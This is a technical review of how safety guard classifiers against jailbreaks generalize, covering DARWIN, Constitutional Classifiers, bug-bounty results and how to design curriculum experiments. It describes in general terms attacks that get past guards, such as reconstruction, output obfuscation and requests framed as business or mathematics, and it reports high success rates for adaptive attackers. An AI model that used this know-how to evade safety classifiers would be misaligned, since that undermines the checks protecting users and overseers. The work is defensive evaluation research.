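All figures come from one training run per method, and the differences in recall are small enough that another run might change them. The recall comparison also uses the guards' own verdicts without holding the false positive rate fixed, so a guard that blocked more prompts of every kind would score higher.

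*DARWIN Guard*, the page from which ZJU-Safety distributes the model, compares an earlier version of the guard with Qwen3Guard on twelve benchmarks. Average recall rose from 85.9% to 91.6%. On BeaverTails, which consists mostly of plain harmful requests, it rose from 75.6% to 82.8%. On JailbreakHub, a collection of jailbreaks that people had shared online, it rose only from 80.4% to 83.2%. Much of the improvement was therefore on undisguised requests.

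### The held-out test and its limits

*DARWIN* tested generalization on attack families kept out of both the attacker's development and the guard's training. It defined families by how the attacks work, not by their wording. It combined 30 strategies from the held-out families with 100 held-out harmful requests, then used a similarity measure and manual review to remove anything too similar to the training data. It kept only prompts that preserved the original harmful intent.

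This carefully separates training from testing, and with the full method, the attack success rate fell from 54% against the first saved guard to 26% against the last. However, "unseen" here means only that the families were left out of the team's own training, and Qwen3Guard's original training may have included some of them. The comparison between methods is still informative because they all started from the same guard.

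The sample of disguise strategies is small. If prompts that use the same strategy mostly succeed or fail together, the test has about 30 independent results, and the margin of error on 26% is about 16 percentage points. The differences between guards are more reliable because every guard was tested on the same prompts, but the test can't show how the guards would do on 30 other strategies.

The prompts were also fixed, and nobody adapted them to the guards. An attacker who tried ten strategies, each with an independent 26% chance, would succeed at least once about 95% of the time.

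A cross-play matrix tests adaptive attackers by pairing each of seven saved attackers with each of seven saved guards, with up to 60 attempts per harmful request. An attack counts as successful if any attempt keeps the harmful intent and the guard labels it safe. The attacker with 150 strategies succeeded on 84% of requests against the guard from the 50-strategy stage. Earlier attackers had low success rates against later guards, so there was little sign that the guards had forgotten earlier attacks. All the attackers come from the same line of development, so these results don't show how the guards would do against attackers developed separately.

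*DARWIN* includes such a test of other systems. It ran its attacker, with the same limit of 60 queries, against four language models that had each been trained in a loop with its own attacker. The attack succeeded on 97% to 100% of requests against three models trained with MAGIC, and on 92% against one trained with Lifelong Safety Alignment. It needed between 3 and 21 queries on average. An attack counted as a success if a judge model gave the answer the highest score for harmful compliance. There are no results for the same models before this training, so it may have made them somewhat harder to attack, but after co-evolving with one attacker they still complied with almost all requests from another.

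*EvoDefense* (2026) reports better results for a guard that stores what it learns from an attack-and-defence loop and needs no retraining for new attacks. AutoDAN-Turbo, an automated attack, succeeded on 43.4% of requests against Llama-3-8B without the guard and 6.2% with it. This result counts as a test against a new attacker only if AutoDAN-Turbo could adjust to the guard's decisions.

### Broad augmentation in Constitutional Classifiers

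Sharma and colleagues obtained good results on unfamiliar attacks without prioritizing current failures. They trained their chemical-weapons classifiers on synthetic prompts and answers, and varied these by translating them, rewording them and applying known jailbreak techniques, alone and in combination. They did not train on the attacks that their automated red-teaming pipeline generated.

The attacks used to test the system targeted ten forbidden questions and drew on published jailbreaks, methods discovered during internal red-teaming, and changes to the text. Prompts that drew no harmful answer from a model without safety training were removed. A held-out set of 5,681 attempts used only techniques and text changes absent from the training variations. It included some entirely new jailbreaks and some designed to defeat classifiers.

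With classifiers, the model blocked 95% of the held-out attempts, compared with 14% without them. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. A classifier can therefore catch many attacks it wasn't trained on without much over-blocking.

The held-out set probably mixes new variants with new families. For example, if the training data contained one text encoding, another encoding would be absent from it but closely related. Sharma and colleagues also chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in their jailbreak dataset, subject to limits on false positives. The held-out attempts appear to have been part of that dataset, so the 95% may be slightly optimistic. Tuning only two thresholds on thousands of prompts leaves little room for overfitting, though, so this is unlikely to explain much of the result.

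In an experiment with a quarter of the training data, adding more kinds of variation generally raised the share of attacks caught at a fixed false positive rate. More data and larger classifiers also helped, and larger input classifiers lost less accuracy on held-out attacks. Output classifiers did better than input classifiers on those attacks, probably because a new way of disguising a request often changes the prompt more than the answer.

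By contrast, Sharma and colleagues found in preliminary experiments that when they trained language models directly on successful attacks to remove harmful behaviour, the improvement didn't reliably carry over to other settings, such as from ordinary text to code. This was one reason they turned to separate classifiers. The comparison is informal because the two approaches differ in much more than their choice of attacks.

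In a test against new attackers, an estimated 183 people actively tried to break a prototype, and none got answers to all ten forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype also blocked many harmless requests. A later system refused far less often, and participants in Anthropic's public challenge broke it within a week. The results on prepared prompts are therefore evidence of generalization, but not of resistance to people who keep trying.

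### Large drops on new prompts and new policies

Other tests of guards found much less generalization. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten public guards on 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. Many of the new prompts presented harmful requests as business or research. Qwen3Guard-8B, the starting point for DARWIN's training, had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B's accuracy fell much less, from 56.2% to 49.7%.

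These figures include correct verdicts on benign prompts, which made up over a third of the public set but only 10 of the 145 new prompts. Recalculating from the reported totals shows that Qwen3Guard caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts and between 29% and 36% of the harmful new ones, so the difference in benign share doesn't explain its fall.

Granite Guardian's small drop is less impressive because it was correct on only half of the harmful prompts, public or new, and so had less accuracy to lose. It labelled only 12.5% of harmful prompts as safe. Most of its other errors on harmful prompts were apparently outputs without a usable verdict, and in 11% of all its responses it answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Its score therefore depends as much on whether it gave a verdict as on whether it recognized harm.

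Young suggests that the guards may have overfitted to public prompts or trained on some of them, but can't prove either. The new prompts may also be harder. In one example, a person who claims to work for a supplier asks how to get access to a company's vendor database. A real supplier might ask the same thing, so a classifier that sees only this message can't tell the two apart. Young also designed the new set around attacks expected to succeed. The set is small, with a margin of error of about 8 points, but a fall of 57 points is too large to come from sampling error.

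This result is a reason to be cautious about *DARWIN*'s average recall of 95.0%, which also comes from public benchmarks. *DARWIN*'s test on held-out attack families is better evidence of generalization, although its results are weaker.

Guards can also overfit to the definition of harm they were trained on. Liu, Baldini and colleagues (2026), in *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training*, studied guards that receive a written policy with each prompt, which should let an operator change the rules without retraining. They compared each guard with the general-purpose model it was made from. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 on a familiar safety policy and on a new one for financial services.

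| Guard | Guard, familiar policy | Guard, new policy | Original model, familiar policy | Original model, new policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 77 | 65 | 83 | 81 |
| ShieldGemma (9B) | 84 | 70 | 84 | 80 |
| Granite Guardian (8B) | 85 | 83 | 83 | 86 |
| Llama Guard 3 (1B) | 73 | 58 | 72 | 54 |

Three of these four guards did worse on the new policy than the models they were built from. Specialized training had apparently taught them to recognize familiar kinds of violation instead of applying the written rules.

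To correct this, Liu, Baldini and colleagues varied the policies during training. They deleted some harm categories from the policy and had a language model rewrite others so that a previously allowed prompt became a violation. A small Llama model scored 71 on the finance policy after ordinary training and 83 with both changes. It scored 67 when the original examples were simply repeated to make the dataset equally large. Rewriting categories without deleting any also gave 67, because the model then flagged everything.

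Training on varied policies helped a small Gemma model less. Ordinary training lowered its score on the finance policy from 81 to 75, and varied policies brought it back only to 80. These experiments tested new rules rather than new ways of disguising harmful requests, and none specifically tested jailbreaks. They still separate the effect of variety from the effect of quantity more cleanly than most studies of attacks do.

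### The results by level

Some tests fall between levels because their designers defined "unseen" differently. The table includes earlier results where they help with the comparison.

| Level | What researchers trained | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New request, some known jailbreaks | Guard | *DARWIN*, nine public benchmarks | 95.0% caught, compared with 92.5% after training on 200 fixed strategies |
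| New variant | Input classifier | *Rapid Response*, altered strategies | Attack success fell by a factor of more than 15 |
| New variant | Language model | GPT-5.6, stronger attacks from the same attacker | Resisted just over 50% to 89%, depending on the test |
| New variant or family | Input and output classifiers | Sharma and colleagues, held-out attempts | 95% blocked |
| New family | Guard | *DARWIN*, held-out strategies | Attack success fell from 54% to 26% |
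| New family | Guard | Sangfor, requests written as mathematics, before training on them | F1 rose from 58.0 to 68.7 over five rounds on other threats |
| New family | Small detector | Piet and colleagues, two automated attack methods | Caught 10% and 14% of the successful prompts |
| Mixed new prompts | Existing guards | Young, Qwen3Guard | Accuracy fell from 91.0% to 33.8% |
| New attacker | Input and output classifiers | Anthropic's public challenge | Four of 339 participants succeeded within a week |
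| New attacker | Language models | *DARWIN*'s attacker against four models from other training loops | 92% to 100% of attacks succeeded |
| New attacker | Language model | Self-RedTeam, attacks planned over several turns | Attack success fell from 76% to 66% |

The rates aren't directly comparable because the studies counted success differently and allowed different numbers of attempts. Gains on new attack families range from large to almost none, and results against new attackers are mostly poor.

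### Whether priority or variety does the work

The best argument for prioritizing current failures is that it removes shortcuts. Suppose a classifier flags text because it is written as a play. It will miss harmful requests in other forms and flag harmless plays, and training on both kinds of failure makes the shortcut less useful. The classifier may then rely on another shortcut, which produces different failures to train on in the next round. If this continues, the harmful request itself may become the only feature that still predicts the labels. Training on random examples would remove a shortcut much more slowly, because the shortcut gives the right label for most of them.

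*DARWIN*'s comparison with and without feedback supports this argument, since feedback also helped on families excluded from training. But a classifier can have many shortcuts, and each round may replace one with another. For instance, most of Sangfor's rounds did little against later threats.

Variety may counter the same shortcuts. If a classifier trains on many unrelated disguises at once, no single disguise predicts harm well, so developers don't need to know which shortcut it currently uses. This argument fits the results of Sharma and colleagues, who reached 95% on held-out attempts without a pool of current failures. It also fits the gains from more kinds of variation, and the failure of repeated examples in the work of Liu, Baldini and colleagues. In AgentPolicyForge, most of the improvement likewise came from training with a fixed set of attack strategies.

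Variety also has limits, because the people or models that think of the variations may all overlook the same kind of disguise. An attacker that searches for failures can find some of these gaps. Sharma and colleagues also used a looser kind of feedback, adapting their classifiers when they noticed weaknesses during development.

An older experiment suggests that the two explanations overlap. *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* (Wallace, Williams and colleagues, 2022) studied classifiers that judge whether one sentence follows from another. Over 20 rounds, people wrote examples to fool a classifier that the researchers kept updating. On an expert-curated test set, classifiers trained on these examples made 26% fewer errors than classifiers trained on examples written without a classifier to fool. Earlier studies had used one to three rounds and often found no benefit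 outside adversarial tests.

The adversarial examples were harder, but they also had more varied vocabulary and sentence structure and fewer accidental clues to the right label. Trying to fool a changing classifier had led people to write differently. The task involved no harmful content, and the writers worked from a small set of passages, so the size of the gain may not carry over to safety classifiers.

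Prioritizing current failures can help a classifier handle new attack families, partly by producing more varied attacks. A rule that only reweights an existing pool of failures lacks this advantage because it can't add new disguises. Developers with a narrow pool will probably gain more from widening it than from refining how they select attacks from it.

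## How to test whether a curriculum helped

A classifier can improve after training on its current failures even if the priority rule contributed nothing. The same round of training often also adds new attacks, benign examples and weight updates, any of which could explain the gain. To find out what the rule added, developers have to change only the rule.

### An experiment that changes only the sampling

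Suppose developers have a checked pool of 3,000 attacks, 1,000 each from families A, B and C. They train several copies of the same starting model, varying only the rule for drawing attacks from the pool. In each round, every copy gets 4,000 attack examples, the same benign examples in the same order, and the same number of weight updates.

The developers need to freeze the pool before they start. In a live loop, the attacker finds different prompts against each copy, so the copies would soon train on different attacks.

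| Control | How the developers draw the attacks | Explanation that the control rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | They draw none | The starting model could already catch the test attacks |
| Uniform sampling | Every attack has the same chance | Any extra training on this pool would have helped as much |
| Random priority | They use the rule's shares but assign them to families at random each round | Uneven, changing shares help whichever families get them |
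| Frozen priority | They keep the shares from the first round | Targeting the initial weaknesses was enough |

The random-priority control, the least familiar of these, reassigns the sampling shares among attack families at random each round. With the miss rates from the earlier example, sampling in proportion to error gives family A 74% of the attack examples. In the random-priority copy, that share might go to C in one round and B in the next. Both copies train on each attack from the favoured family about three times per round, compared with 1.3 times under uniform sampling. If the repetition or the changing mix helps, both copies benefit, so the developers can credit the priority rule only with the remaining difference between them.

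A similar control changed the interpretation of older work on curricula. *When Do Curricula Work?* (Wu, 2020) compared thousands of orderings of training examples while the training set gradually grew. On standard benchmarks, a random order worked at least as well as ordering by difficulty, so any benefit came from the growing size of the training set. Going from easy to hard helped when training time was short or labels were noisy. Developers who rush to fix a new attack may face both conditions, so the benchmark result doesn't rule out a benefit for safety classifiers.

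None of the guardrail studies discussed so far assigned priorities at random as a control, although *DARWIN* matched the amount of training data across its variants and *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* compared several ways of selecting from one batch.

A priority rule uses extra computation to score the pool before each round, which can bias the comparison, so developers should also test it against a copy trained with uniform sampling that uses the same extra computation for more training. If the rule gives extra weight to both false alarms and missed attacks, they should test the two parts separately, because changing the benign examples can change the false positive rate by itself.

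### Repeated runs and a common false positive rate

Two training runs on the same data can produce different classifiers because random choices, such as the order of the examples, differ between runs. Developers therefore need to repeat every version of the experiment with several seeds, which are the numbers that control these choices.

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) tested language models that train against a learning attacker, using three seeds for each version of the training. Removing any one component of the training raised the average attack success rate and tended to widen the spread between seeds. The spread matters to a developer who will deploy only one of the resulting models, and a single run per version could not have shown that it changed.

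The number of seeds limits how small a difference the experiment can detect. If miss rates vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, two rules tested with three seeds each must differ by about 3.4 points to be significant at the 5% level. With ten seeds each, the threshold falls to about 1.4 points. *DARWIN*'s gain of 2.5 points over a fixed pool of 200 strategies comes from one seed per method.

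The developers then set a separate threshold for each trained copy so that all the copies have the same false positive rate. Zhang and colleagues report results for their self-assessment method this way. At a false positive rate of 1%, the method flagged 94% of the high-priority conversations that a stronger classifier had flagged.

It is hard to match two classifiers at a very low false positive rate. If a classifier blocks 10 of 10,000 benign prompts, its measured rate is 0.1%, but its true rate could plausibly be between 0.05% and 0.18%. Two classifiers with the same measured rate of 0.1% may therefore block quite different amounts of traffic. Developers should choose the threshold on one set of benign prompts and check it on another, which should include harmless prompts in each disguise.

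### Leaving out one attack family at a time

To test whether the rule helps with new kinds of attack, developers can remove one attack family from the pool, train every copy on the rest, and measure how many attacks from the missing family each copy catches. They then repeat this with each of the other families, putting the previous one back each time. They should also remove benign prompts that use the missing family's disguise. Otherwise the classifier would see that disguise only in harmless text and could learn to treat it as a sign of safety.

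This procedure requires many training runs, such as 200 for ten families, four sampling rules and five seeds. But if developers hold out only one group of families, as *DARWIN* did, that group may be unusually easy or hard. Rotating through all the families also shows which ones the classifier can learn to catch from related attacks and which need examples of their own.

Developers can also test a classifier on attacks from people whose work was kept out of training. Cunningham and colleagues tested some of their classifiers this way, on about 7,000 exchanges. This prevents a classifier from scoring well by recognizing the habits of particular testers it was trained on. It doesn't guarantee that the test includes new attack families, since two testers can use the same technique.

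Both kinds of test use fixed prompts. Scores on fixed attacks overstate robustness because nobody chose those attacks to beat the final classifier, whereas a real attacker can keep searching until an attack gets through.

### Reading a cross-play matrix

A cross-play matrix tests whether a training loop is making lasting progress. Suppose attacker 1 trains against classifier 1, classifier 2 trains on the resulting attacks, attacker 2 trains against classifier 2, and so on. The developers save every version and run each attacker against each classifier. The invented numbers below are attack success rates.

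| Pattern | Attacker | Classifier 1 | Classifier 2 | Classifier 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 1 | 60% | 20% | 10% |
| | 2 | 70% | 50% | 20% |
| | 3 | 75% | 60% | 40% |
| Cycling | 1 | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| | 2 | 10% | 60% | 10% |
| | 3 | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Forgetting | 1 | 60% | 15% | 45% |
| | 2 | 65% | 50% | 15% |
| | 3 | 70% | 55% | 40% |

Reading along a row shows how successive classifiers do against one attacker. Reading down a column shows how successive attackers do against one classifier.

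Under progress, the rates fall along every row and rise down every column, so both sides are improving. Under cycling, classifier 3 has the same weaknesses as classifier 1, and attacker 3 has gone back to attacker 1's attacks. Under forgetting, classifier 3 resists attacker 2 well but lets through 45% of the attacks from attacker 1, compared with 15% for classifier 2. The oldest attacker now does better against classifier 3 than the newest one does.

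Developers who test each attacker only against the classifier it trained on would see attack success rates of 60%, 50% and 40% under both progress and forgetting. To tell the two apart, they need the other cells of the matrix, which test attackers against classifiers they didn't train on. Every classifier in the matrix also needs the same false positive rate, because one that simply blocks more prompts would lower the success rates in its whole column, which would look like progress.

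Matrices built from few tasks are noisy. Man and colleagues built theirs from 65 pairs of tasks, so a single pair changes a cell by about 1.5 points. A weakness also won't show up in a matrix if none of its attackers uses it, and attackers from the same training loop tend to miss the same weaknesses. Developers comparing two priority rules in live loops can partly correct for this by running each loop's attackers against both loops' classifiers.

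### A fresh attacker with a stated budget

The hardest of these tests uses an attacker that was not used in training and can adapt to the final classifier. The result means little unless developers also report how many queries the attacker may send per request, what feedback it gets after each one, and how much time or money it has. They should give the attacker's success rate at several points, such as after 1, 10 and 60 queries.

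The choice of attacker matters as much as the budget. *DARWIN* compares seven automated attackers against the same guard, Qwen3Guard, with a limit of 60 queries per request. On HarmBench requests, the weakest attacker succeeded 59% of the time, while the strongest succeeded 99.7% of the time and averaged under three queries. A developer who tried only the weakest attacker would have greatly overestimated the guard's robustness.

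The attacker should start afresh against each copy of the classifier. Reusing prompts that beat one copy would bias the comparison against that copy, because the attacker selected them for getting past it. For the same reason, developers shouldn't compare a new classifier with an old one on attacks found against the old one.

Sharma and colleagues replayed a random tenth of the prompts that human testers had sent to their prototype. The attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model with ordinary safety training, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both input and output classifiers. Their improved classifiers did even better, but the researchers warn that this result may not be fully representative because the testers had never targeted the improved system.

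### Human attackers against the first Constitutional Classifiers

None of the human tests of Constitutional Classifiers compared priority rules, but they show how much effort a test with adaptive attackers takes. For the prototype, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 of about 800 applicants and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. The active participants together spent about 4,700 hours over two months (plausible range 3,200 to 7,400).

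They submitted 113 reports. Nine contained answers to more than six of the ten forbidden questions in at least half the detail of an unguarded model's answers, and none contained answers to all ten. When Sharma and colleagues required full detail, no report contained answers to more than five. One apparent universal jailbreak exploited a software error that let the model continue for up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer. Such errors matter for the product's safety, but a comparison of curricula should count them separately.

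The prototype's resistance to attack is hard to interpret because it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic. Attackers may have failed because it detected their disguised requests or because it blocked nearly anything close to the subject. In Anthropic's public challenge, participants broke a system within a week that refused far less, but other differences between the tests could also explain that result. Challenge participants got an automatic grade for each attempt, while most prototype testers got feedback once before a final submission, and the questions were different.

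### Letting the classifier read the whole exchange

Further testing of the first-generation design, which had separate input and output classifiers, uncovered two kinds of attack that got past it. Reconstruction attacks scatter a harmful request through the prompt in harmless-looking pieces, which the model then puts together. Output obfuscation attacks get the model to word its answer so that it looks harmless without the prompt.

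Cunningham and colleagues responded with the exchange classifier. It first checks the prompt alone, then the answer in batches of tokens together with the prompt. Reconstruction attacks often become visible once the model starts assembling the pieces, and substitute words in an answer are easier to recognize next to the instructions that introduced them.

The repair required no new curriculum. Cunningham and colleagues gave their ordinary input classifier the answer as well as the input, without any training specific to exchanges. But this classifier was larger than the output classifier that had previously checked the answers, and the new system cost about 50% more to run, so some of the gain may come from the larger model.

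Two later systems also read the whole exchange but use less compute. One is a cascade of two classifiers, and the other uses a linear probe for its first stage. High-risk vulnerabilities are the serious gaps defined in the first section. The intervals in the table are calculated from the reported counts.

| System | Protected model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Queries | Rate per thousand queries (95% interval) | Production traffic refused |
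|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 (0.010 to 0.032) | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 (0.001 to 0.032) | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 (0.003 to 0.021) | 0.036% |
| Cascade with a probe | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 (0.0001 to 0.028) | 0.050% |

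All three newer systems had lower discovery rates and refused less traffic, so they didn't gain robustness by blocking more. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes the last system's 0.05% refusal rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers. The baseline for that figure is the 0.38% increase in refusals that Sharma and colleagues measured on 5,000 conversations with an earlier system. The drop from the first-generation design in the table is about a third.

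The result also depends on who attacks. Participants in the bounty programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage cascade, but experts outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools.

### How much 13 and 2 vulnerabilities can show

The discovery rate for the exchange classifier rests on only two vulnerabilities. If vulnerabilities turn up independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. For an observed count $n$, the exact 95% interval runs from $L$ to $U$, where

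$$P(X \ge n \mid L) = 0.025, \qquad P(X \le n \mid U) = 0.025$$

and $X$ is a Poisson count with the given average. For 13 vulnerabilities, the interval is 6.9 to 22.2. Dividing by 695 gives 0.010 to 0.032 per thousand queries. For 2 vulnerabilities, it is 0.24 to 7.2, and dividing by 226 gives 0.001 to 0.032.

The intervals overlap almost completely, but rates with overlapping intervals can still differ significantly, so a direct test is better. If both systems had the same true rate, each of the 15 vulnerabilities would have a 24.5% chance of being found in the exchange classifier, which received that share of the queries. It would then have two or fewer about 25% of the time. The data are therefore compatible with a large improvement or none. Anthropic would have needed roughly 2.5 million queries against each system to have an 80% chance of detecting a true halving of the rate.

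Pooling the results from the three newer systems gives stronger evidence. They had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and a result at least this favourable would occur only 4% to 5% of the time if the newer systems were no better than the older design. But this calculation overstates the evidence if one skilled tester finds several related vulnerabilities, because those vulnerabilities are not independent.

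The tested systems also protected different models, and no interval accounts for that difference. A newer model may refuse more attacks by itself or follow complicated disguises better, although Cunningham and colleagues think the choice of model matters little because the classifiers largely determine robustness.

For the two cascades, Anthropic raised the top bounty to $35,000, paid more for universal jailbreaks than for narrower ones, and gave testers sample questions with their grading lists. It replaced four of the eight target questions. In the test of the prototype, testers answered the easiest question in more than 30 reports and the hardest in four, so new questions alone could change the discovery rate considerably.

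Even the number of queries depends partly on the classifier. Cunningham and colleagues counted only queries from users whose refusal rate exceeded 5%, to leave out people who were using the programme for other purposes. A tester whose attacks rarely triggered the classifier could fall below 5% and be left out too.

Developers who compare two curricula can avoid most of these problems by putting each classifier around the same model, assigning testers to the classifiers at random without telling them which one they have, and keeping the questions and payments the same.

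### One model as the attacker's guide and judge

Many tests use a language model to grade each attempt and let the attacker see the grade. If the same model also decides the final score, the attacker can succeed by finding answers that the grader overrates, as the testers of the prototype did.

Grading errors that affect both classifiers can hide a real improvement. Suppose one classifier stops every harmful answer and another stops only half, but on 20% of requests an attacker can produce harmless text that both classifiers allow and the grader mistakes for harmful. The first classifier's measured attack success rate is then 20% instead of zero, and the gap between the two classifiers looks smaller than it is.

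Graders can also miss successes. In the public challenge, Anthropic's grader refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of the submissions for one question. Anthropic estimated that rerunning the grader with corrections would have changed the outcome of 0.26% of submissions.

Rescoring the outputs with a second judge helps check whether the results depend on the model that scored them. In *DARWIN*, GPT-4o guided the attacks and scored the results. When Gemini 3.1 Pro rescored the same outputs, no attack success rate changed by more than 2 percentage points, so the results don't depend on one model's quirks. However, both judges used the same scoring rules and would share any error in them. Developers should therefore also have people review a sample of the final answers without knowing which classifier was in use.
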